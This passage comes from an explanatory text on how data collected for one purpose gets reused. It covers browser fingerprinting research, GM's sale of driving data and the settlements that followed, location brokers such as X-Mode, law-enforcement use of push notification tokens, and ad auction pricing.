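Much of the gap comes from who took part. Panopticlick attracted people who cared about privacy and technology, who tend to have unusual setups. The French site had ordinary readers, 98% of them in one time zone and nearly all with French as their first language, so time zone and language did little to tell them apart. Sample size matters too, because a larger group is more likely to include two devices with the same fingerprint. Gómez-Boix and colleagues checked this by drawing samples of 118,934 fingerprints, matching the size of an earlier study that had found 90% of desktop and 81% of mobile fingerprints to be unique. In the smaller samples, 56% of computers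 and 29% of mobile devices had unique fingerprints, so size explains only part of the difference. Browsers had also been abandoning plugins, and scripts could no longer fetch the whole font list through Flash.

Neither number is the true rate for the web. An advertising company with customers in many countries sees every time zone and language, so those traits are more informative to it than they were to the French researchers, but it also has to tell apart many more devices. A common fingerprint is also fragile protection. When Gómez-Boix and colleagues took computer fingerprints that matched more than 50 others and changed a single trait, such as the list of languages, more than 85% became unique.

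*How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis and colleagues, 2024) used browser data that 8,400 paid participants in the United States agreed to share in December 2023. The User-Agent header now averaged 4.6 bits, less than half of Eckersley's figure. Browser makers had cut the detail in it, and Chrome and related browsers had begun to return the same list of plugins for everyone. About 60% of participants still had a unique fingerprint, although uniqueness is more likely in such a small sample. Lower-income users were at greater risk. Berke and colleagues also showed that browser traits could be used to infer a user's age, gender, income level and race, which a random cookie number could not reveal.

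### Whether advertisers use fingerprints

Fingerprints can identify browsers, but that does not prove advertisers use them to do so. Finding a fingerprinting script on a page does not prove it either, because the script could be there to catch fraud. In *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting*, Liu, Dani and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing a browser's fingerprint and watching how advertisers reacted.

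The researchers built an automated browser that first visited 40 pages about computers, so that it looked like a computer shopper's. It then visited sites that auction their advertising space inside the visitor's browser, which let the researchers record every bid, including losing ones. They also recorded the web traffic and counted chains of redirects and cookie-syncing events. In some runs the browser kept its real fingerprint, and in others an extension replaced it with one from another real device, changing the browser's headers and its answers to scripts. The IP address stayed the same.

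| Run | Redirect chains | Syncing events | Web traffic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies kept, real fingerprint | 36,446 | 888 | 313,094 |
| The same again | 37,929 | 895 | 318,208 |
| Cookies kept, false fingerprint | 6,345 | 421 | 109,802 |
| Cookies deleted, real fingerprint | 9,796 | 624 | 124,543 |
| Cookies deleted, false fingerprint | 9,606 | 632 | 119,673 |

When cookies were kept, the false fingerprint cut redirect chains by more than four fifths and syncing events by about half. Two runs with the real fingerprint gave nearly identical results, so the drop seems to be more than noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that advertising companies use fingerprints to recognise and target people.

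The rest of their data supports a weaker conclusion. Advertisers usually bid more for someone they recognise, so a false fingerprint should have lowered the bids. The median bid did fall by about a fifth, but the average rose by 18 to 30%. Once the researchers deleted the cookies, changing the fingerprint made almost no difference to the traffic. If companies could recognise the browser by its fingerprint alone, the run with the real one should have stood out. The results could also be explained by fraud detection, since companies may have stopped serving advertisements when an old cookie arrived from what appeared to be a different machine. Liu and colleagues do not rule this out, and they acknowledge that some sites may have detected their automated browser. Results also varied between runs with the same settings. With cookies kept and a real fingerprint, the comparison run in the second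 experiment produced only 11,242 chains, less than a third of the number in the first.

The researchers also tested whether sites used fingerprints to restore deleted cookies. They cleared the browser, revisited the same sites, and looked for cookies that returned with the same value when the fingerprint was unchanged but not when it was faked. They logged 378 such instances, involving 90 combinations of cookie name and site, and inspected all 90 combinations by hand. Some values varied with time and others seemed random, so they could not conclude that fingerprinting had restored any of them. *SoK*, a survey of web tracking research by Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues (2025), cites a 2022 study that did detect the practice, on 1,150 of the 30,000 most popular sites. Liu and colleagues suspect that timing and site data can produce results that merely resemble cookie restoration.

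Liu and colleagues also ran the test from Germany and California, where privacy law gives people a way to refuse tracking. After the browser had opted out through an advertising industry website, the German run recorded 132 syncing events with a false fingerprint, against 27 and 34 with the real one. They take this as a sign that companies may use fingerprints to share data about people who have refused. In the main experiment, however, the false fingerprint had reduced syncing. Both results suggest that servers respond to the fingerprint, but neither shows what the companies do with it. All the tests ran on Linux, which few ordinary users have.

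### Fraud detection and the problem of purpose

Fingerprinting has uses that most people would accept. A bank can record the fingerprint of a customer's device and ask for extra proof of identity when someone logs in from a device that does not match. A site can catch an automated program that identifies itself as Chrome on Windows but draws text the way a Linux server does. Google's reCAPTCHA, which tests whether a visitor is human, relies on fingerprinting, according to *Fingerprinting the Fingerprinters* (2020). Site owners may also want to identify AI agents that browse on a user's behalf.

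Security may now be the main reason for canvas fingerprinting. In May 2025, Luo, Ritter and colleagues visited the 20,000 most popular websites and recorded the pictures that scripts drew and read back (*Canvassing the Fingerprinters*, 2025). They found canvas fingerprinting on 12.7% of the sites that loaded. Because each fingerprinting company tends to use its own test picture, they could often tell whose script had run. The most widespread script belonged to the bot detection service of Akamai, a company that delivers web traffic for other sites. In 2014, by contrast, an advertising company, AddThis, supplied over 95% of the canvas fingerprinting scripts that researchers found. The most common test picture in 2025 appeared on about 3% of the popular sites, which limits how far any one company could track people this way. The crawl covered only home pages, so it would have missed scripts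 that run at login.

A site can't easily accept fingerprinting for security and refuse it for tracking, because the two uses can share the same code. Luo and colleagues found the test pictures of FingerprintJS, a free script, on 462 popular sites. Some copies belonged to advertising companies such as AIdata and MGID. The firm behind the script also sells a commercial version, mainly for security, that gives customers an identifier for each visitor. Customers can use the identifier as they please, and the firm advertises "personalization to anonymous users" as one possibility. A site owner can see that a script draws a picture and sends off a number, but not what the supplier does with the number on its own server.

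Some fraud detection also requires recognising a device across different sites, as tracking does. A bank needs to recognise a device only on its own site, and checking whether a browser reports false details need not involve recognising it at all. But a fraud company can warn one shop about a device used to defraud another only if it recognises the device in both places. By 2010, according to an analyst's report that Eckersley quotes, a company called Iovation had a reputation database covering millions of PCs. Such a record could also be useful to advertisers, without any change to the script or the device.

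Browsers cannot easily separate the two purposes either. According to *Byte by Byte* (2025), fingerprinting scripts typically do other work for the page, so blocking the whole script may break the site. Vekaria and colleagues list automatically detecting a script's purpose as an unsolved problem.

### Google's change of position

Google once openly opposed fingerprinting for advertising. In 2019 it wrote, "We think this subverts user choice and is wrong." It objected that people can clear their cookies but have no comparable control over a fingerprint. Its advertising platform policies therefore prohibited customers from "using device fingerprints".

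On 18 December 2024 Google announced that it would drop this prohibition from 16 February 2025. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, Google presented the new policies as having "privacy at the core". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, replied the next day. *Our response to Google's policy change on fingerprinting* (2024) called the change "irresponsible" and quoted Google's own 2019 statement against the company. The ICO did not consider fingerprinting a fair way to track people, because someone who clears all site data can be recognised again at once. It also warned that fingerprinting could now take over the functions of third-party cookies.

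Fingerprinting remained subject to the UK's consent rules for cookies after the ban was dropped, because the ICO treats it as gaining access to information on a person's device. A company that wants to use it for advertising must be open about it, obtain freely given consent, and be able to erase the data on request. The ICO called this "a high bar to meet", published draft guidance the same day, and said it would act against businesses that broke the rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced ICO investigation into Google's use of fingerprinting in advertising* describes only a plan to engage with Google, despite its title, and its timeline lists no later step.

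Chrome now reveals less in its User-Agent header, but Google abandoned its proposed Privacy Budget, which would have limited how much identifying information a page could extract. Google dropped it partly because of fears that it would break websites and give trackers something new to exploit. Chrome also kept third-party cookies, so advertisers can use fingerprints alongside cookies there and do not need them as a replacement.

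It is unclear how much the new policy changed what advertisers do. Liu and colleagues published their evidence in 2024, while the ban was still in force, so if their interpretation is right, some advertising companies were already using fingerprints. Luo and colleagues crawled sites three months after the ban ended, but earlier studies had counted different sets of sites in different ways, so the crawl cannot show whether fingerprinting increased. The ban had applied only to customers of Google's advertising products, and an advertiser who broke it would have been hard to catch, for the same reason that researchers struggle to tell tracking from fraud detection.

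## Telemetry: from fault reports to records of behaviour

Browsers revealed some of the details used in fingerprinting to help developers find errors. Many programs also automatically send reports about their own operation and use to the company that made them or to a supplier it has chosen. This data is called telemetry.

### What a report contains

A crash report typically gives the program's version, the operating system, the hardware model, the error, and the functions that were running at the time. It may include a copy of part of the computer's memory, which can hold a fragment of whatever the user was writing. A usage report records ordinary events, such as a user opening the settings page. Developers need both because a program that works on their own machines may fail on hardware they have never seen, and few affected users complain. They also use counts of how often each fault occurs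 to decide which to repair first.

Suppose that a map app crashes. The table shows what its developer can learn from storing progressively more about the event.

| What the developer stores | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|
| "Map screen crashed, version 4.2" | Version 4.2 has a fault |
| The same, with a device number | Whether 50 devices crashed once or one device crashed 50 times |
| The same, with the time and place | Whether the crashes follow an update or a weak mobile signal, and where the device was |
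| A year of these records | Where the owner probably lives and works |

The device number, the time and the place each help developers fix the fault. Stored together for long enough, they also show a person's movements, although nobody set out to record those. If the app reports every launch as well as every crash, this record becomes detailed much faster. Koops calls this kind of change imperceptible, since each addition looks like a slight improvement to debugging.

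### Windows error reports and the NSA

When a Windows program crashed, a box appeared, asking the user to send Microsoft the details. Lee explains in *Two really simple things Microsoft can do to make Windows more secure* that the company wanted to know which program had failed and what state the computer was in so that it could find the bug.

In December 2013, Der Spiegel's *Inside TAO-Tailored Access Operations* disclosed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was also collecting these reports. The magazine had seen internal documents about Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that breaks into computers. Lee credited Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, and the magazine's journalists with the disclosure.

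The unit's staff entered an identifier for the target's computer, such as its IP address, into an NSA system. When that computer next sent a crash report, a search tool called XKeyscore could pick the report out of the internet traffic the agency was monitoring. *NSA spying on Microsoft Windows crash error reports* (Cluley) points out that Windows sent these reports unencrypted by default. The NSA therefore did not need Microsoft's help or access to its servers. According to SiliconANGLE (2014), the reports could reveal weaknesses in the computer's software and which devices the owner had plugged into it. Much of the information that helps an engineer repair a computer also helps an intruder break into it.

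CBS News' *Microsoft responds to report NSA snooped in Windows* describes one of the documents, in which someone at the agency had jokingly rewritten the Windows error message to warn that the information "may be intercepted by a foreign sigint (signals intelligence) system".

The documents are good evidence that the NSA could do this, but weak evidence that the method mattered much, and Der Spiegel itself thought it had little practical importance. In *NSA Collects MS Windows Error Information*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2017) asked whether a large collection of crash reports could instead help the agency discover unknown flaws in Windows. Microsoft has little reason to investigate a fault until it affects many customers, but a spy may need only one obscure fault. Schneier had no evidence that the NSA had tried this.

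This was interception by an outsider, so it was closer to a breach than to function creep. Encrypting the reports in transit would have kept the NSA from reading them. Lee called the problem "trivially easy" for Microsoft to fix. But encryption in transit doesn't help when the company that receives the telemetry sells it.

### Driving data from General Motors cars

General Motors (GM) introduced OnStar in 1996. A module in the car connected the driver to a GM representative, who could pass information to the emergency services after an accident. Faster mobile connections made the module useful for much more. When asked at a 2015 investor conference how GM could make money from OnStar, an executive said that 4G "makes such a difference in how much data we can get".

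*In the Matter of General Motors LLC*, a complaint that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced in January 2025, describes two data collection programs that ran inside GM's cars. GM settled, so no court has tested the allegations at trial.

GM created the first program, which the FTC calls Task A, for internal purposes and ran it on a limited number of vehicles. From the moment the driver started the car, it recorded the car's position, speed and direction every three seconds, with a trip number that joined the points into a route. By 2019 it also recorded a persistent identifier tied to the vehicle identification number (VIN), so anyone with the data could link a car's separate trips. GM's privacy assessments show that by 2018 the program's main purpose had become external "data monetization". It grew from about 500,000 vehicles to about nine million, a number that one customer's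 contract required.

That customer could license the data onward with GM's approval. First Wejo, a British data company, and then Jacobs, an American consultancy, supplied it for planning roads, analysing outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops. The data was precise enough to follow one driver's car as it circled a hospital's parking garage. An industry group that includes GM had warned a court about this kind of record in 2020, citing research showing that four random points in time and space identify a person with 95% accuracy.

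GM presented its Smart Driver feature as a way for drivers to improve. They could earn badges and see how they had driven on each trip. The program also logged hard braking, rapid acceleration, speeds above 80 miles per hour and seat belt use, along with the time and place. GM agreed in December 2016 to supply Smart Driver data to Verisk, and in August 2019 it signed a similar contract with LexisNexis Risk Solutions. Both firms compile consumer reports, which insurers use much as lenders use credit reports. GM gave them names and addresses as well as driving records, and some drivers then lost their insurance or had to pay more for it.

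Drivers had technically agreed to this. At the dealership, a single button enrolled them in both Smart Driver and alerts about low tyre pressure or oil changes, but the summary afterwards mentioned only the alerts. Anyone who declined the earlier OnStar terms saw a warning that the car would lose its automatic crash response. Some cars from 2019 onwards had a setting that hid their location, but it was off by default. Dealership staff allegedly received bonuses for signing people up, according to *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026).

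Kenn Dahl, who owned a software company near Seattle and had never caused an accident, uncovered the sales by asking why his insurance premium had risen by 21% in 2022. An agent told him that his LexisNexis file was a factor, according to the New York Times article quoted in beSpacific's *Automakers Are Sharing Consumers’ Driving Behavior With Insurance Companies*. Dahl requested the file, which LexisNexis was legally required to give him. It was 258 pages long and, as ZDNET reported, listed 640 trips that he or his wife had made in their Chevrolet Bolt over six months.

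The reporter Kashmir Hill published Dahl's story in March 2024. GM ended its contracts with Verisk and LexisNexis that month and shut down Smart Driver in June. Dahl could find out about the data sharing because he had the right to see his consumer report, but GM never told drivers whether their cars were among the nine million whose locations went to Wejo or Jacobs.

### The order against General Motors

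The FTC voted 2–0 to make its order against GM final. For five years, GM may not give location or driving behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, it must obtain express consent before collecting, using or sharing such data, and must let drivers obtain and delete their data and switch off precise location wherever the car allows it. GM must also delete data it collected without consent, set a retention schedule, and ask the companies that received the data to delete their copies, according to letters the FTC sent in January 2026 to those who had commented on the draft order (*In the Matter of General Motors LLC et al*, 2026). GM can still send a car's location to the emergency services without consent.

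Two trade associations, one for insurers and one for data companies, asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban. They argued that it would hurt drivers and make it harder for insurers to offer policies priced on how people drive. The FTC replied that drivers could still send this information to their insurer through a phone app or a device in the car. This is close to Nissenbaum's idea of a transmission principle, because the insurer may receive the same facts but the driver has now chosen to send them.

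State authorities added the financial penalties. In May 2026, California announced a $12.75 million settlement with GM, its first case enforcing the rule that companies should keep only the data they need. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) alleges that GM kept driving data long after OnStar needed it and then sold it. GM reportedly earned about $20 million nationwide from sales to Verisk and LexisNexis. The investigators also found that the sales had not raised Californians' insurance premiums, probably because state law bars insurers from using such data to set rates. That restriction did not stop GM from selling the data.

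On 29 October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle with 36 attorneys general, led by those of Oregon and Washington, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026). The attorneys general said nearly 10.3 million drivers were affected, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. Smalley also reports an allegation that GM told more than 370,000 enrolled customers they were not enrolled, then later removed them from the program without telling them and left their data with the brokers and insurers.

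The two state settlements cost GM more than ten times what it reportedly earned from Verisk and LexisNexis, although those earnings exclude the Wejo and Jacobs licences. GM may have to pay more. Texas is still pursuing its own lawsuit, and Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026) reported in April that a federal judge had let most claims in a proposed class action proceed against GM and both data firms.

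### Analytics kits and location brokers

GM built its own collection system, but most app developers use a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code from another company. A small developer who wants to know how many people finish the sign-up page can register with an analytics supplier, add its kit to the app, and insert a line of code that starts it. The supplier often charges nothing. Users' phones send events straight to the supplier's servers, and the developer sees charts on a website. The developer may never look at the events themselves, and would have to inspect the app's network traffic to learn exactly what they contain.

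The kit runs as part of the app, so if a user lets a weather app see their location for the local forecast, the kit can usually see it too. Similarly, Vekaria and colleagues explain that a web page that includes an outside script effectively gives it the site's own privileges. They report that almost 90% of websites now set tracking cookies in their own name, and that outside scripts create 96% of those cookies. Such third-party code also runs inside some AI chat services.

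*Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (Binns, 2022) follows a web standards group in defining tracking as collecting data from several contexts and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. By that definition, a developer who counts the crashes in one app is not tracking anyone. A supplier whose software kit is in hundreds of apps automatically collects data from several contexts. The records are easy to join because each phone has had an advertising identifier that different apps could read.

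X-Mode Social, a data broker in Virginia, offered app developers a kit that collected users' locations. Unlike a free analytics kit, it was openly about location and paid developers according to how many users' phones supplied data, but the data flowed in the same way. In November 2020 Joseph Cox, a reporter at the news site Motherboard, examined the network traffic of the prayer app Muslim Pro and saw it sending users' locations to X-Mode, whose customers included contractors to the US military. Within weeks, Apple and Google told developers to remove the kit from their apps.

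The FTC later brought a case against X-Mode. By the National Law Review's count, it was one of four cases the agency brought over location data in 2024, before the GM complaint. The FTC alleged that X-Mode's software kit was in more than 300 apps and that the company collected over 10 billion location points a day worldwide, each with an advertising identifier. X-Mode sold this raw data, and until May 2023 it had no policy of removing visits to sensitive places such as clinics. It had also compiled a list for a medical research company of people who had visited certain doctors' offices around Columbus, Ohio.

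X-Mode gave some developers sample wording for their privacy notices. According to the FTC, the wording mentioned advertising and analytics but omitted the sales to government contractors. A developer who copied it in good faith would have misled users. In April 2024, the FTC finalized a settlement that bars X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, from selling data about sensitive locations.

### Telemetry that does not identify anyone

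Makers defend telemetry by saying it makes products safer and better. In its response to the October settlement, GM said that data from connected cars enables "safer, more helpful and personalized experiences". The FTC accepted part of this argument, since its order exempts emergency location and software updates. But most of the public benefit comes from totals. A road planner looking for a dangerous junction needs to know how many cars brake hard there, but doesn't need their VINs.

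A maker can reduce what it collects by having the device do the counting. A car, for example, could add up its own hard stops and send one figure a month, without times or places. The maker can also delete detailed records soon after engineers have used them. Short retention would have stopped GM from selling old driving records, but it would have done little about Task A, because GM transferred that data to third parties almost instantly.

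A maker that wants to know what share of its devices crashed today, for example, can also have each device add random noise to its answer before sending it.

1. Each device simulates a coin toss. On heads, it reports the truth.
2. On tails, it tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever really happened.
3. A device that crashed therefore says "yes" 75% of the time, and one that did not crash says "yes" 25% of the time.
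4. If a share p of all devices crashed, the company should receive "yes" from about 25% + p/2 of them. When 300,000 of a million devices say "yes", the estimate for p is 10%.

A single "yes" proves little about the device that sent it, even to someone who intercepts the message. The total is typically off by about 0.1 percentage points with a million devices and about 3 points with a thousand, so the method suits large companies better than small ones. It cannot replace a crash report, because an engineer fixing an unusual fault needs the true details from a machine that has it.

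Repeated reports weaken the protection. If a device has the same fault every day and tosses fresh coins for each report, it will answer "yes" on about 15 days out of 20, while a healthy device will do so on about 5. Researchers measure this exposure as privacy loss, the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which the probability of a report can differ between one true state and another. Here the probabilities are 75% and 25%, so the factor is 3 and the loss is about 1.1 per report. The losses from separate reports add up.

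Apple has used a more elaborate form of this method on its phones and computers since 2016, for purposes such as learning which emoji are popular. In 2017 Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues reverse-engineered the macOS code to measure the noise it added. They found a privacy loss of only 1 or 2 for each item, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 every day. A loss of 16 corresponds to a factor of almost nine million, though this is a worst case and not an estimate of what Apple learned about anyone.

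Apple disputed the calculation, saying that it did not combine different types of data about a person, discarded identifiers such as IP addresses, and limited how long it stored the reports. Those safeguards are reasonable, but they depend on how Apple handles the data on its servers, whereas the noise was supposed to protect users whatever Apple did. Apple had not published the settings, so users who agreed to share their data could not have known how much protection they were getting.

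## Push tokens: from message delivery to police evidence

GM and X-Mode repurposed telemetry because insurers and other buyers would pay for it. Push tokens became a way to identify people even though they had no such market. Police wanted them because a token can link an anonymous chat account to a name through records that Apple and Google keep.

### Why alerts pass through Apple or Google

An app is often not running when a message arrives for its user. If dozens of apps stayed awake to keep checking their own servers for messages, they would soon drain the battery, so the phone keeps one connection open for all of them. On iPhones, this connection goes to the Apple Push Notification service, which Apple introduced with iPhone OS 3, according to The iPhone Wiki's *Apple Push Service Protocol*. On most Android phones, it goes to Google's Firebase Cloud Messaging.

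Samarin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *The Medium is the Message*, trace an alert through Google's service. Apple's works in much the same way.

1. The app registers with the delivery service, usually when the user first opens it or allows notifications.
2. The service issues a push token, a string of characters that stands for this app on this phone.
3. The app sends the token to its maker's server, which stores it with the user's account.
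4. When somebody sends the user a message, the server looks up the token and passes it to Apple or Google along with the payload, meaning the contents of the alert.
5. Apple or Google finds the phone that matches the token and forwards the payload over the open connection. The phone hands it to the app, which displays the alert.

Two unrelated app makers hold different tokens for the same phone, so they cannot link their records by comparing tokens, as they could with the advertising identifier that X-Mode collected. This helps protect privacy, but Apple and Google must still know which phone each token leads to in order to deliver notifications.

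App makers can hardly avoid Apple and Google. Rival push services such as OneSignal and Airship use Google's service to reach Android phones. Of the 21 secure messaging apps that Samarin and colleagues examined, only Briar did not use it. Briar checks for new messages itself and asks the user for permission to use the battery without restriction.

### What Apple and Google can see

In a letter to the attorney general, US senator Ron Wyden called Apple's and Google's push notification services "a kind of digital post office" (Wyden, 2023). The companies learn which app received an alert and when, which phone it went to, and which Apple or Google account belongs to that phone. Even without the text of the alerts, this could show that someone uses a dating app or an app for managing an illness, and at what hours.

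Sometimes they also receive the text. Samarin and colleagues captured these alerts from the messaging apps Signal and JusTalk when one test phone messaged another.

| Contents of the alert | Signal | JusTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Time Google sent it | Yes | Yes |
| User numbers of sender and recipient | No | Yes |
| Sender's name | No | "Charlotte" |
| Message | No | "Hello Dustin! How are you doing?" |

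By default, Google also stores an alert if the phone is offline. Both of these carried a lifetime of 2,419,200 seconds, or 28 days.

### From a username to a name

Suppose someone describes a crime in a chat app under an invented username. The app's maker knows what that user did but perhaps not who they are. Police can get the user's push token from the app's maker and take it to Google, which doesn't know the username but holds the same token and knows who owns the phone.

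A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Bend Bulletin as *The FBI's new tactic* (2024), describes how the FBI used a push token to identify a suspect. A man had used TeleGuard, an encrypted Swiss messaging app, to share video of a child he was accused of abusing. TeleGuard advertised that it saved no user data, but it had a push token for his phone, which a foreign police officer obtained and passed to the FBI. In response to an emergency request, Google provided the names of six accounts linked to the token and the IP addresses they had used. One account name contained the man's name. According to the FBI's affidavit, some of the IP addresses belonged to a neighbour whose Wi-Fi he had borrowed, so those addresses alone would have led police to the wrong home.

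In New York, police investigating the abduction and killing of a food delivery driver got a token from Talkatone, an internet calling service, and Apple matched it to the iCloud account of one of the two people later charged. In Michigan, prosecutors used tokens from the encrypted app Wickr to find two men who had shared images of child abuse. One prosecutor told the court that until recently it had been impossible to identify a Wickr user. Police could identify all of these suspects without reading their messages, so encryption did not protect them.

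The Justice Department defends the method as lawful and useful for arresting offenders. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that police first use such methods only against terrorists and child abusers, then extend them to others, perhaps one day including people seeking abortions. The Post found more than 130 warrants and court orders that demanded push data or mentioned its importance. The earliest it described, from 2019, concerned alleged supporters of Islamic State. Others involved drugs, guns and Covid relief fraud, and the reporters found none involving abortion. Police therefore also used the method for less serious crimes, but the records do not establish that they began with the gravest cases and expanded from there.

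### The ban on disclosure

For at least four years after those 2019 orders, hardly anyone outside the companies and the police knew about the practice. In spring 2022, Wyden's office received a tip that foreign governments were demanding push records. When his staff asked Apple and Google, the companies replied that the US government restricted what they could make public. On 6 December 2023, Wyden published a letter asking the Justice Department to let the companies reveal whether they had received such demands, publish totals, and notify affected customers unless a court had temporarily forbidden it.

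Apple then confirmed the restriction in a statement to Reuters, saying, "In this case, the federal government prohibited us from sharing any information" (quoted in Schneier, 2023, *Spying through Push Notifications*). A source told Reuters that American and foreign agencies had been using the data to connect anonymous users of messaging apps to accounts.

That week, 404 Media and Court Watch, a publication that searches court files, found a record of the US government seeking push data to identify a suspect's device. 404 Media cautioned in *Here's a Warrant Showing the U.S. Government is Monitoring Push Notifications* that this might not be exactly the practice Wyden had described. The Post's later findings removed most of that doubt.

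Koops's word "imperceptible" does not fit this case, because the companies had noticed the change but the government stopped them from discussing it. One of them changed its rules within a week of being able to discuss it.

### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

Apple first responded to the letter by adding a passage to its guidelines for police, which said they could learn which account belonged to a token "with a subpoena or greater legal process". Days later, Apple replaced the passage without an announcement. The new version, which The Hacker News' *Push Notifications from Apple and Google* compares with the first, requires a search warrant or an order under section 2703(d) of the federal Stored Communications Act. *Apple now requires a judge's consent to hand over push notification data* (Satter, 2023) reported that the new rule matched Google's, and Google told AP (2023) that it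 had always required a court order. Apple's rule was still in its October 2025 guidelines.

The table gives the definitions from Apple's transparency report for the second half of 2025 and the number of American push token requests of each type.

| Legal process | Does a judge review it? | What investigators must show | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Often not | The least of the four | 63 |
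| Pen register order, for live data other than content | Yes | They certify that the data is relevant to an investigation | 3 |
| Other court order, such as a 2703(d) order | Yes | Reasonable grounds to believe the data is relevant and material | 70 |
| Search warrant | Yes | Evidence that a search will probably find proof of a crime | 56 |

A judge's order can therefore be a 2703(d) order, which is easier to get than a warrant. A third of the requests still came with only a subpoena, which should not be enough under Apple's own rule.

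The rule also does not cover emergencies. Apple may hand over data voluntarily if it believes in good faith that someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In three of the four cases that the Post examined closely, Apple or Google supplied the data without a court order, probably for this reason. Google told AP that its response to requests from foreign governments depended on local law and other considerations, including international norms.

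### How many requests Apple receives

After the letter, Apple began publishing separate figures for push token requests, which it had previously counted among account and device requests. The government has allowed it to publish these figures only for periods from July 2022 onward. The first six rows below come from Apple's *Push Token Requests*, and the last comes from its report for the period that row covers.

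| Period | Requests worldwide | Tokens | Requests where Apple gave data |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2022 | 70 | 794 | 54 |
| January–June 2023 | 119 | 234 | 90 |
| July–December 2023 | 232 | 1,180 | 181 |
| January–June 2024 | 277 | 545 | 164 |
| July–December 2024 | 312 | 743 | 191 |
| January–June 2025 | 393 | 966 | 278 |
| July–December 2025 | 489 | 867 | 332 |

Government requests to Apple for push token data have risen sevenfold in three years. The number of requests is a better measure than the number of tokens, because a single request can cover hundreds of tokens. Israel once asked about nearly 700 in one request, and Apple gave it no data, according to 404 Media's *Apple Gave Governments Data on Thousands of Push Notifications*. The United Kingdom now makes more requests than the United States. It made 290 of the 489 requests in the latest period, each for one token, and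 Apple answered 80% of them.

The new rule seems to have reduced how often Apple provided data in the United States, at least at first. According to 9to5Mac, Apple provided data for 88% of American requests in the first half of 2023, 66% in the second half and 28% in the first half of 2024. Apple changed its policy in December 2023, too late to explain much of the first drop, but the timing fits the second. By late 2025 the share had risen to 51%. Investigators may have learned to bring court orders, but this is a guess because Apple does not break down its responses by type of request.

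These figures are incomplete. Google counts requests for push records together with other requests for account data, so outsiders cannot tell how often it hands over push records. Apple reports US national security orders separately, in bands of 500, and the law forbids it to specify what data they sought.

Apple and Google needed a lasting record of which phone each token led to, and the police had legal means to demand it. This did not depend on advertisers wanting the records, and there is no sign that either company profited from answering the police. Any company with a readable, central record can face the same demands, including the makers of AI chatbots, which have also received warrants. Apple and Google had forced X-Mode's software kit out of apps in 2020, but a court is harder to refuse than a data broker, so Apple's main choice was how much proof to require.

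### Empty and encrypted alerts

App makers can at least keep message text from the delivery service. Samarin and colleagues tested how many did so in early 2023. They chose apps with more than a million installations whose descriptions mentioned privacy or security, modified a phone's software to record everything the apps received from Google, and sent messages to that phone from a second one.

Of the 20 apps that used Google's service, 11 exposed personal information to it. Ten of them revealed user identifiers, seven revealed names and two revealed phone numbers. Skype in its default mode, WeChat, Discord and JusTalk also exposed message contents, even though JusTalk promised its users end-to-end encryption. The apps' privacy policies did not specifically disclose this exposure. Google tells developers not to list transfers to a "service provider" as sharing on the privacy labels in its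 app store.

The other nine apps used one of two methods. Signal, WhatsApp, Threema, Element and Kik sent an alert with no personal information, which prompted the app to fetch the message directly from its maker's server. Facebook Messenger, Telegram, Session and KakaoTalk put the content in the alert but encrypted it first, so Google could not read it. Seven more apps used these methods to hide the message but left names, phone numbers or identifiers visible.

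An empty alert requires an extra connection to the app's server, and Google discouraged developers from using them. A post on Google's developer blog advised developers to "send as much data as possible" in the payload and mentioned encryption as an option through a separate library. Apple tells developers to leave out sensitive data, or to encrypt it if they must include it. Samarin and colleagues think most of the developers were careless or unaware, and they place much of the responsibility on Google, which offers the service free and has no legal duty to make it private by default.

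Both methods protect only the contents. Google still learns when Signal sends something to a particular phone, and the app's maker must still store the token, even if it keeps little else. An investigator could follow the token from an empty alert as the FBI did with TeleGuard. Removing that route would mean giving up the central service, as Briar did, and using more battery.

The text can also leak after delivery. In a Texas trial reported in April 2026, FBI testimony showed that agents had recovered incoming Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone even though Signal had been removed from it. They took the messages from the phone itself and did not need Apple's servers. *FBI Extracts Deleted Signal Messages from iPhone Notification Database* (Schneier, 2026) quotes someone who took notes at the trial as saying that an iPhone stored message previews if the user let Signal show them on the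 lock screen. 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages* reported that Apple soon issued a fix that stops iPhones from keeping these previews and erases those already saved.

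## Who profits from a second use, and who pays for it

There was no market for push records, but most of the other second uses were sales. GM reportedly earned about $20 million from Verisk and LexisNexis, or roughly two dollars for each affected driver. GM did not have to offer drivers anything for their trip records, and many would presumably have refused two dollars.

Reuse is tempting because the company has already paid to collect the data. GM had fitted modules to its cars and built the servers behind them, so sending a copy to another buyer cost it almost nothing. Selling a copy doesn't use up the original either, so GM could supply two rival data firms at once. The price GM agreed with the data firms took no account of the drivers whose insurance became more expensive. Economists call a cost like this, which falls on someone outside the transaction, an externality.

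### How an auction prices one visitor

Advertising has the best-documented prices for identifiers. Publishers, the websites that sell ad space, offer it through ad exchanges, and prices are quoted per thousand impressions, or showings of an ad. *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) describes auctions in which the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid or the seller's minimum price, whichever was higher. The exchange kept a share and passed the rest on to the publisher.

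If the exchange finds its own cookie in the browser, it can look up which audiences it has placed the visitor in, such as car enthusiasts, and advertisers can bid accordingly. Without the cookie, the auction still runs, but advertisers have to judge by the article's subject and the visitor's location and device. These invented bids, in dollars per thousand impressions, illustrate how the extra information can affect what advertisers offer.

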